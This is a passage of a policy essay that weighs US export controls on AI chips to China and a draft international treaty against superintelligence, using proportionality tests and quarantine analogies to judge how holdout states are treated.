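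That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip with the same score as the H100 but more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials would now review applications case by case for chips that scored below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold, and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The US government would also take 25%.

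The Chinese government then limited imports. In July an American official told Congress that very few H200s had arrived. By November, about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026). Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why.

Two days later, a new rule closed a different gap. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies had apparently been free to rent chips abroad that they could not lawfully buy. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a data centre anywhere needs a licence if it uses the controlled chips to provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China or another listed country. The limit is 12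 million TPP, the combined score of about 750 H100s. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before a Senate committee. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China, but said that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

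### Which aim would justify a quarantine?

Officials have given several reasons for the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the 2022 and 2023 rules covered chips "critical for military advantage". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described the December 2024 rules as an attempt to delay China's advanced AI and hold back its chip industry. The November 2026 rule lists more specific dangers, including weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage. The H200 rule is more about staying ahead, since its conditions are partly meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

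The military aim is the easiest to defend, because it resembles self-defence. But a chip is several steps from a weapon, unlike the missiles Kennedy kept out of Cuba, and the United States also builds AI for its armed forces. There is a good case for denying chips to Chinese weapons laboratories and their suppliers. Denying them to every Chinese company requires evidence that the government could use those companies' chips too. A 2017 Chinese law that obliges companies to cooperate with intelligence work is at least some evidence of this.

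Preventing accidents and misuse is closest to the aim of an ordinary quarantine. But if that is the purpose, the controls are under-inclusive, because they do not limit what American companies train on the same chips. The government could regulate those companies under other laws, but anyone who defends the controls on safety grounds should be able to say which laws do this.

Protecting a competitive lead would not justify a quarantine, just as a health department may not confine someone to protect another person's job. The best reply is that a lead gives a careful developer time to test its models before a rival catches up. That would make safety the aim again, but only if the leader used the time for testing.

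The H200 rule makes most sense as a way to protect an American lead. Exporters had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders, but that requirement doesn't make the exported chips safer. The H200 was also two generations behind Nvidia's best chips by November 2026. Selling older chips preserves a lead, but it doesn't make them less dangerous, and an old chip can do more harm than it could when it was new if researchers learn to train models with fewer calculations.

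The 25% payment is even harder to connect with safety. A health department that let carriers pay to leave isolation would struggle to convince people that the carriers were dangerous. Officials may have decided that the H200 no longer posed much of a threat, but in that case the payment had nothing to do with protection.

### Have the controls worked?

Smuggling is substantial, though nobody knows its scale. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) describes a Texas ring that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. In another case, prosecutors charged three people linked to a California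 company with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars. American authorities are also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, diverted chips to China. If the controls are meant only to cause delay, smuggling does not prove that they failed, as with Rothstein's leaky quarantine.

Chinese companies have also struggled to make enough of their own chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), a blog post by Introl, a company that installs data-centre hardware, says the roughly 900,000 H200-class chips that China could buy under the new policy are twice the country's production capacity for 2026. That implies a capacity of about 450,000 chips, but the estimate comes from a vendor and deserves little weight.

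Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, since American companies also had more money and an earlier start. However, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who had little reason to flatter American policy, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

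DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released that December, on 2,048 H800s, chips that the 2022 thresholds had allowed. Defenders of the controls conclude that the government set those thresholds badly, while critics conclude that Chinese engineers learned to use computing power more efficiently because chips were scarce, and both could be right.

The critics' main argument is that banning all sales would push China to build up its own industry, while selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology. Huang made this argument to lawmakers, in remarks summarised in Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). Nvidia would profit from those sales, but that does not make the argument wrong. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese-made chips had already taken over much of the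 home market by August 2026.

China's response to the H200 weakens Huang's case, though. Washington approved sales, but Beijing kept most of the chips out, so permission to sell was not enough to create dependence. Huang could answer that the approval came three years too late, after the controls had convinced Beijing it could not rely on American suppliers. But China had been subsidising its chip industry since well before 2022, so the controls probably sped up a policy it would have followed anyway.

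On this evidence, the controls probably pass the suitability step if the aim is delay, because they have made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies. The number of months gained is unknown, and defenders have yet to show that the delay prevented any particular harm.

### Location checks, monitored clouds and named buyers

Location checks would restrict buyers much less than a refusal to sell. In one design, a server at a known location sends a request to a chip and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip declared to be in neighbouring Johor, Malaysia, was not in mainland China, nearly 2,000 kilometres away.

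Nvidia already has a tool for verifying which chips a data centre holds and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. The company said in November 2026 that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use it. A smuggler could disconnect a chip, but the loss of contact would at least show inspectors where to look.

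Such checks could replace much of the licensing for shipments to Malaysia or Brazil, where the stated worry is diversion. They do not help with chips sold to China itself, where the worry is how the chips are used at the authorised address. China may also object to the checks. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20, though Nvidia denied that the chip had them. A buyer may find the checks more intrusive than a ban, as would a holdout that preferred doing without a technology to admitting inspectors.

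A location check also cannot show who is using a chip. Chinese companies lease about 65% of Johor's data-centre capacity, according to S&P Global figures cited by The Korea Times. Monitored cloud access addresses this problem. The chips stay abroad, and the operator checks its customers, watches for very large training runs, and can cut off users who break the terms. A Chinese hospital could then rent the computing power it needed without receiving any chips.

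The hard part is deciding how many chips anyone may rent without a licence. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. The 750 H100s that the November rule allows could supply that in roughly five months, enough to train a model like V3, which was among the world's best in late 2024. That limit seems generous if the aim is to prevent dangerous models, but a much lower one would catch many more harmless users. Monitoring is better than a low limit at distinguishing harmless users from those training dangerous models, if the operator can see enough of what its customers run.

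Licences for named buyers are narrower still in principle, but they depend on the officials who grant them. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a company approved to buy H200s. Reporters found its listed premises empty, and records tied its owners to a firm on an American restricted list. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. These approvals are a poor test of buyer-by-buyer licensing, much as Enhorn's years in hiding were a poor test of the instructions he was given. They do show that officials need time and independence to distinguish legitimate buyers, such as hospitals, from front companies.

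In places like Malaysia, a combination of the three measures would probably protect the United States about as well as country-wide licences do. The necessity step is harder to apply to China, since American inspectors cannot visit freely and a company's promise may not bind its government. The most plausible lighter measure for China is monitored access from abroad.

### Who bears the cost

Chinese officials have objected to the controls from the start. In 2022 the foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to maintain its technological dominance, and that December China complained to the WTO. The United States replied that trade judges should not review national security matters. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry promised "countermeasures" after the November 2026 rule. China's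 accusation is fair only to the extent that the United States is trying to keep a technological lead rather than keep chips out of weapons programmes.

Nvidia's losses are smaller than they look. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut the company's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, but Nvidia's finance chief expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were already waiting for the chips. The harm to Chinese scientists may matter more, but nobody seems to have estimated how much medical or climate research they have had to abandon or delay.

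The middle tier of the January 2025 controls is the hardest part to defend. It included 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland and Portugal, and the government had not found that either was dangerous or had let chips leak to China. The European Commission protested that selling chips to EU countries was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Many countries would never have reached the cap, so the burden would often have been slight. But even a slight burden needs a reason, and this tier was over-inclusive, like the fence around Chinatown, because it consisted of whichever countries the government had not put in the other two.

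The rule of November 2026 is better in this respect, because it names five countries and gives diversion as the reason. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates also needs licences, except for approved buyers, and that chip designers in Israel face immediate disruption. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting one other official. Data centres also had little warning. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that providing computing power was not subject to export controls. According to National Law Review, BIS now maintains that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been unlawful since 2023. Operators who relied on the earlier advice have a complaint much like Bank Mellat's.

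The exemption for American companies in the five countries is also doubtful. An owner's nationality is weak evidence of whether chips will leave a warehouse in Johor, and two of the best-known smuggling cases involved people operating from Texas and California. Exempt companies do have to report, which is a sensible lighter measure. The United States could offer the same terms to any local company that reports its chips and lets someone verify where they are, as the Montreal Protocol did for non-members that kept to its limits. Malaysia has required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025, and its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports. A Malaysian hospital that can account for every chip should not have to wait longer for its order than a nearby American company.

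## How a draft agreement against superintelligence treats states that do not join

The American chip rules are the policy of one government, which can change them when it likes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote similar restrictions into a draft treaty, with unusually explicit terms for states that stay outside it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The paper defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Members would promise not to build superintelligence until they knew how to build it safely, which could take decades.

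The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of the same text, titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It has the same thresholds and nearly the same rules on force, but it gives power to different bodies.

Both limit the total number of calculations that anyone may use to train a model:

- **Up to 10^22 operations**, developers need no permission.
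- **Between 10^22 and 10^24**, they need approval, and inspectors may monitor the training.
- **Above 10^24**, training is illegal unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception, for instance for medical technology.

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, which would have been about three times the limit. People could keep using existing models but train them further only with up to 10^23 operations.

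A second limit applies to hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, where inspectors can check how the owner uses it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24. An owner of unmonitored chips could therefore easily train a small model but would struggle to train a banned one. The limit is much lower than the roughly 750 H100s that Chinese companies may rent without an American licence.

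Scher and colleagues think the agreement has to reach every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

### What a non-party loses and keeps

The table compares what members and non-parties could get under the draft.

| | Members | Non-parties |
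|---|---|---|
| AI chips | sales normally approved, and tracked | sales normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | only if the governing council agrees | sales normally refused |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | no restriction | only with the technical body's approval |
| Renting monitored chips in member states | yes, within the training limits | yes, by default |
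| Using existing AI models online | yes | yes, by default |

The access allowed in the last two rows makes the denial much less severe. A hospital in a non-party could still rent computing power abroad or use an existing model to help read scans. Scher and colleagues note that members could later ban both kinds of access "if need be", but do not say what would justify a ban. Since inspectors already monitor the rented chips, members should at least have to show that the monitoring had failed before imposing one.

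The third row is harder to defend. The draft counts a chip as advanced if its maker used a 28-nanometre process or a newer one. The 28-nanometre process dates from about 2011, so the rule covers the main processor of almost any recent phone or laptop. Read literally, it would require a member to get approval to sell a phone to a non-party, whereas American companies can sell most phones to China without a licence. Members have a good reason to withhold manufacturing equipment, since a state might use it to make its own AI chips. But Scher and colleagues themselves say that phone chips are easy to tell apart from AI chips. A general exemption for finished consumer and medical goods would barely reduce the members' safety.

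Article I also goes beyond trade by allowing only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Scher and colleagues list the ability to possess chips "without a protective response from other states" as a reason to join, which suggests that a non-party's data centre might provoke one.

A member may leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the same ground as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it must remove every chip cluster above the limit from its territory, along with its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. This is meant to stop a state from building up an industry as a member and then leaving with it. North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why members might worry about this.

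However, the rule also takes equipment that a state owned before it joined, and the withdrawal article doesn't mention compensation. A country with its own chip plants could therefore leave with less than it brought in, which is a reason not to join. The members could instead take back only what the state had acquired through membership and pay for anything else they wanted it to shut down.

### The steps before and after force

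Article XII authorises what the draft calls Protective Actions against anyone who tries to build a superintelligence, whether inside or outside the agreement. They work as follows:

1. **Evidence.** A member needs credible evidence that a state or group is working towards superintelligence or is about to start.
2. **Milder steps.** Except in emergencies, members first try measures such as trade sanctions, freezing assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
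3. **Force.** As a last resort, a member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not annex territory or try to change the regime.
4. **Public statement.** The member explains its purpose, names the activities and assets it is targeting and states the conditions under which it will stop.
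5. **End.** It stops once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or the member itself concludes that the threat has passed.
6. **Review.** The agreement's Executive Council examines whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted.

These steps follow proportionality review fairly closely, and the duty to state the end conditions publicly is a stronger protection than any Mary Mallon received. But the evidence requirement is weaker than it looks, because Article II tells members to assume that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. If a non-party trained a very large model to design medicines, members would treat the size of the training run as evidence that it was aimed at superintelligence.

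Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training. That is a fair reason to treat a large training run as suspicious and demand an inspection, but not to bomb a data centre whose owner has offered to let inspectors in.

The draft agreement's milder steps against holdouts are all penalties or appeals for action. The list is open-ended, so members could add an offer of inspection, money or safe computing abroad, but they do not have to. The necessity step of the least restrictive means test requires more than leaving such offers optional, because an offer burdens the holdout less than a sanction and may work better on a government that fears looking weak.

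A single member may act without asking the others first, so the review afterwards matters a great deal. In Scher and colleagues' version, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus, so neither could lose a review unless it voted against itself. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, the council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected by all the treaty's parties. Most of its decisions need only a majority, so the others could rule against a great power that had used force wrongly.

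In both versions, only members can start the dispute procedure. A non-party has no right to see or answer the evidence against it before an attack, which is a far more serious omission than the British Treasury's failure to hear Bank Mellat. Members also agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but that promise cannot bind the attacked state, because a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't accepted it.

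Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which refers to cases where an armed attack occurs. A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could leave no time to respond, and they cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. The strikes show that states act this way, but they don't establish that states are permitted to. Warren's distinction between starting an attack and making one more likely counts against the members' claim to self-defence, though it is less persuasive if humanity might not recover from the first accident.

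### Why a limit on chips needs a limit on research

A chip limit works only while dangerous training needs many chips, and researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls threefold each year. To give the same protection, the chip limit would have to fall as fast:

*Limit after t years = 16 ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^t*

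With a threefold gain each year, the limit falls from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, 2 after two and 0.6 after three. The training thresholds shrink at the same rate. In a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 operations, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 operations today.

Newer papers give a wide range of estimates, though some rely on the same 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates that study's result, from 231 language models, as a halving of the required computing every 8.4 months. At that rate, the limit would fall from 16 chips to one after four halvings, or about 34 months. The study's 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months per halving, which gives a range of a year and a half to nearly five years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a gain of roughly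 two to six times a year, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about six for modern models, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of three to sixty.

| Yearly gain | Limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until limit is 1 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 years |
| 3 times | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 1.5 years |
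| 60 times | 0.3 | under 0.01 | under 0.001 | 8 months |

Scher and colleagues set the thresholds low to leave a margin, so a smaller gain might not be dangerous immediately. But a fixed limit would not last for decades under any plausible estimate. Members would eventually have to inspect ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if possible.

The draft agreement would also restrict research. Members would ban or monitor work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, helps people train outside monitored facilities, or improves AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. The version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website is broader. It covers any work that makes developing or using AI more efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Officials could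 also monitor where researchers are and who employs them. The narrower version seems preferable, because many ways of running an existing model more cheaply don't bring anyone closer to superintelligence.

A research ban would affect fewer people than inspecting every computer, though it may sound more restrictive than a chip limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. The ban would burden them heavily, and the members should help them find other work, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists after the Cold War.

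*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers some reason to hope that a less restrictive approach would be enough. It traces most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to a new model design, the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. If efficiency depends on scale, a ban on large training runs would itself slow progress, and small clusters would gain less than the table suggests. But much of that evidence is extrapolated, and one discovery could change the calculation. The transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, according to a figure that Scher and colleagues cite. Another gain of that size would reduce the limit from 16 chips to about 2.

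Research is also where a holdout can do the most damage without building anything. If its scientists publish a way to train models with less compute, the safe limit on compute falls in every country at once, and nobody can undo the publication. Members can refuse to fund, teach or collaborate on banned research, but they can't stop a holdout's scientists from doing it on their own. This is a stronger reason to seek an agreement with the holdout than to cut off contact with its scientists, who are the most likely to understand a warning and pass it on.

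### Inspection without membership

Scher and colleagues allow for one state, Taiwan, to accept inspection without joining. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes membership difficult. They suggest an arrangement for AI similar to the one that covers Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it regards itself as bound by the treaty's principles and lets the IAEA inspect those facilities under an agreement with the United States.

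The draft has no general rule that lets a non-party trade as a member does if it proves that it keeps the limits. Sales to non-parties are only "presumed" to be refused, so the technical body could perhaps approve them for a state that admitted inspectors, but Article I still reserves supervised chips for members. The result could resemble India's exemption, with special terms for a state the great powers need and none for the others. The members could avoid this by adding a rule like the one in the Montreal Protocol.

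Such a clause would matter more here because ordinary members have so little say. In Scher and colleagues' version, only the two council members can adopt amendments, and other members can only suggest them. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing every training run above 10^22 operations. A government might sincerely accept all the limits and still refuse to give two foreign powers a veto over its research. The website version partly addresses this objection. Every member has a vote in an annual conference, an international agency does the inspecting, and a training run may go ahead if the agency has neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days.

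Members also keep some flexibility, since their military and other sensitive facilities may get less extensive visits from foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring. A holdout worried about its own sensitive facilities could fairly ask for the same terms.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes another model, in which an international organisation should certify states whose regulation of AI meets a common standard. Other states would refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified states, or to import goods from them if AI had played a part in the supply chain. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^24 operations, within a range of proposals from 10^21 to 10^25.

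Their export ban is much like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft. The import ban is broader and works mainly as an inducement, since refusing to import a shirt does not make a dangerous model safer. It would also be hard to enforce. Customs officers could not detect CFC solvents in a finished circuit board, and a shirt would show even less trace of the AI its maker used to plan deliveries. As more firms use AI, the ban could grow to cover nearly everything an uncertified state exports, much as the sanctions on North Korea spread from weapons parts to seafood.

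Certifying whole states also penalises careful laboratories, which lose their trade when their government fails the test. The United States made the same mistake when it refused shrimp caught in turtle-safe nets because they came from uncertified countries. Inspectors could avoid this by certifying individual data centres whose operators cooperate even though their government refuses.

### When the limits should end

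Scher and colleagues' agreement has no end date. They suggest that members might lift the restrictions once researchers have a long record of solving safety problems, experts agree that the methods work, strong controls on misuse are in place, and an internationally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution. Like a disease carrier who must stay in the hospital until someone invents a cure, a holdout can do little to meet these conditions. It could behave perfectly for ten years and remain cut off.

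In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training, while a few less capable states stay outside. He recommends that the agreement run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on these conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

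A fixed term has the advantage that the members must justify the restrictions again, whereas the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea continue unless it votes to lift them. But Finke notes that developers might spend the last years of the term preparing to race ahead, so the end date could itself be dangerous. It might be safer to keep the limits on training for longer, but let each restriction on a non-party lapse unless the members renew it based on current evidence.

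Finke and the draft by Scher and colleagues differ most sharply over withdrawal. Finke would let members leave on only four months' notice, because a non-signatory might acquire enough chips to catch up with them. He chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a data centre for the most advanced AI, so members would have time to stay ahead. If no such outsider existed, he would not include a right to withdraw. Under the draft, a state that left would have to surrender the chips it wanted to use to stay ahead.

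One capable holdout could therefore cause Finke's agreement to collapse even if every member meant to keep it. This strengthens the case for restricting such a state's chips, but also for offering generous terms for inspection, since frightened members may leave on suspicion alone. Governments have not settled these questions, and Finke describes efforts to reach an international agreement as still in their very early stages.

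### When the harm is extinction

The balancing rule multiplies the extra risk a measure removes by the size of the harm, so any restriction can seem to pass when the harm is everyone's death. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, argues that if any cause could justify limited military action or even war, "saving the human race ought to qualify".

An invented example suggests that a measure can still fail the balancing test, at least if we count only people now alive. Suppose a small holdout has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of building a superintelligence, which would then have a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss is 80,000 lives a year. Denying the holdout chips removes 90% of that risk and saves 72,000 lives. A full embargo removes 95% and saves another 4,000. If the embargo also caused 4,000 deaths a year, roughly the number Korea Peace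 Now attributed to delays and funding shortfalls in aid to North Korea, it would save no more lives on balance than denying chips alone.

Nobody knows the chance to within a factor of ten. If it were 1 in 1,000, the embargo would save 40,000 more lives than denial, but if it were 1 in 100,000, the embargo would save only 400 more. Anyone who already favours or opposes the embargo can therefore find a defensible estimate to support their position.

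The result changes completely if we also count future people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives. The embargo's small extra reduction in risk would then be worth about 5 billion expected lives a year, which would outweigh almost any burden it could impose. Population ethicists have long disagreed about whether future people should count in this way, and a treaty council is unlikely to settle the question.

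Bostrom takes the argument further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon from a few household materials. Among billions of people, someone would use one. Bostrom argues that such a world could probably survive only with much stronger global governance and extremely effective policing, perhaps including constant surveillance of everyone. He does not recommend building such a system now, and he accepts that it could entrench a tyranny.

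If training keeps getting cheaper, an ordinary computer might one day be such a black ball. Restricting one holdout would then achieve little, because any household could be a source of danger. Bostrom's argument therefore supports acting early, while the hazard still needs rare equipment and the restrictions can be narrow. It gives less support to harsh treatment of a state that could be inspected now.

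Some philosophers, such as Bradley Monton in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), would avoid such demanding conclusions by ignoring very small probabilities. This does not help much against Scher and colleagues, who start from a 10% chance of extinction. It is also a doubtful reason to dismiss a single restriction that reduces the risk by one in two million, because many such restrictions could together remove a serious risk, as Nozick saw when he discussed banning small dangers one at a time.

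The 10% figure is open to dispute. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%. These are informed guesses about somewhat different events, and a holdout may reasonably disagree with them. Its disagreement does not entitle it to impose the risk on everyone else, since even a 5% chance of killing everybody is far higher than the risk states accept from a nuclear plant. But members cannot reasonably treat that disagreement as proof of recklessness.

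A better reply is that the restriction may cause a catastrophe too. Neil Manson argued in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that a rule against every possible catastrophe defeats itself, because the remedy might also bring one about. Suppose air strikes on a nuclear-armed holdout carried a 1% chance of a war that killed a billion people. That is an expected loss of 10 million lives, so in a world of 8 billion people the strikes would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points to save more lives than they took in expectation. They might also push the holdout to hide its work or speed it up. When both the restriction and the holdout's work could cause enormous harm, the members can't decide by the size of the harm alone and have to compare the probabilities.

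Even if balancing never ruled anything out, the earlier steps of suitability and necessity would still apply. Scher and colleagues write that a superintelligence must not appear "even once", which sounds like an aim of zero risk. No embargo or air strike could guarantee that, so members would have to ask how much each measure reduces the danger. Blocking vaccines or food fails the suitability step because it does nothing to stop a training run. Refusing to sell phones fails the necessity step if a ban on AI chips and chip-making equipment gives the same protection.

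The necessity step cannot rule out a harsher measure that is even slightly safer than every alternative. But as with the invented embargo earlier, several milder measures together may be at least as safe. Members could combine chip denial with inspection, monitored computing abroad and payments to a holdout's researchers, and then ask whether an embargo would make them any safer. It might even make them less safe, since a government that has lost all its trade has no reason left to admit inspectors.

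## Does isolation limited to dangerous technologies respect a refusal?

Members who deny a holdout AI chips but continue other trade with it can claim to respect its decision not to join. The holdout may reply that it lost something valuable because it refused. The cases so far differ widely in what people lost, how strong the evidence of danger was, and what would have ended the restriction.

| Case | What the restriction covered | Evidence of danger | Who reviewed it | Offered in return | What would end it |
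|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Mallon | contact; cooking for others while she was free | laboratory tests, later 25 cases at a hospital | a judge, in 1909 | a job in a laundry | nothing she could do |
| Enhorn | contact | HIV and one known infection | Swedish courts, then the European Court | medical and psychiatric care | a court's decision |
| Kaci Hickox | contact and travel | work with Ebola patients, but no symptoms | a judge in Maine | monitoring in place of quarantine | the end of the incubation period |
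| Chinatown, 1900 | contact and trade across the line | nine deaths in twelve blocks | a federal judge | little | the health board's decision |
| India, 1974–2008 | capability: nuclear goods | a test using a supplied reactor | the suppliers | nuclear trade | from 1992, inspection of every facility; in 2008, seven commitments |
| North Korea | capability, then most exports | repeated nuclear tests | the Security Council | exemptions for aid | a Council vote |
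| Montreal Protocol | capability and trade: the chemicals and related goods | damage to the ozone layer | the members | normal trade for outsiders who complied | proof of keeping the limits |
| American shrimp ban | trade in shrimp | turtles drowning in nets | WTO judges | access to the American market | at first a copy of the American programme, later equal protection |
| AI chips | capability: chips and rented computing | possible military use | the US government | some older chips, for a fee | a change of American policy |
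| Draft AI agreement | capability: chips and equipment to make them | the size of a training run | the members | rented computing, existing AI models | joining, or perhaps special terms |

Courts reviewed the restrictions on individuals and on Chinatown. States mostly had to rely on the governments restricting them for review, except in the shrimp dispute. The cases differ most in the last column. A state outside the Montreal Protocol could recover its trade by behaving safely, without joining, while Mallon could do nothing to secure her release from the island.

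### Withholding, obstructing and disabling

A member can withhold its own goods from a holdout or refuse to buy the holdout's. It can obstruct trade between the holdout and others. Or it can disable what the holdout has already built, for example by sabotaging a data centre.

Withholding a technology doesn't normally require the other party's consent. Oderberg's *Should there be freedom of dissociation?* argues that a freedom to dissociate follows from freedom of association, and that it should protect people from having to act against their consciences. A mining company that did not want its uranium used in a bomb could make the same argument. The argument fits export controls less well, because Nvidia wants to sell its chips and the American government stops it. Although this gives Nvidia a complaint against its own government, it doesn't give a Chinese buyer a right to the chips.

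Members do need to show some danger if they promised to trade, as WTO members have, or if the holdout has come to rely on goods that nobody else makes. A buyer refused by one supplier loses only that supplier, but an agreement among all suppliers to refuse affects the buyer much as a blockade would.

Obstruction restricts two parties, and one of them may have done nothing to attract suspicion. The members have no grounds for stopping two holdouts from trading rice, but if one is selling the other centrifuges, the members may stop the sale if they have evidence of danger. They need that evidence because neither state has agreed to their rules. A third country may have consented in advance, as UN members did in a general way when they accepted the Security Council's authority. The United States can make a similar argument about rented chips, because it may attach conditions to goods it allows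 companies to export. That argument works poorly for a data centre that bought its chips before the government announced the condition.

Disabling a state's dangerous technology needs either the state's agreement or strong evidence of a serious danger that lighter measures would not remove in time. South Africa dismantled its own nuclear weapons voluntarily. A state that joined the draft AI agreement would agree in advance to give up its chips if it left, but a state that never joined has not agreed to this. Mistakes in disabling are also harder to correct than mistakes in withholding, because members can sell a wrongly withheld chip the next year but can't bring back technicians they killed in an air strike.

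Members therefore generally need more evidence to obstruct than to withhold, and more still to disable. But the harm does not always increase in that order. If every producer withheld insulin, far more people would die than if somebody sabotaged an empty data centre, so members still have to weigh the burden in each case.

### Refusing to join is not an attack

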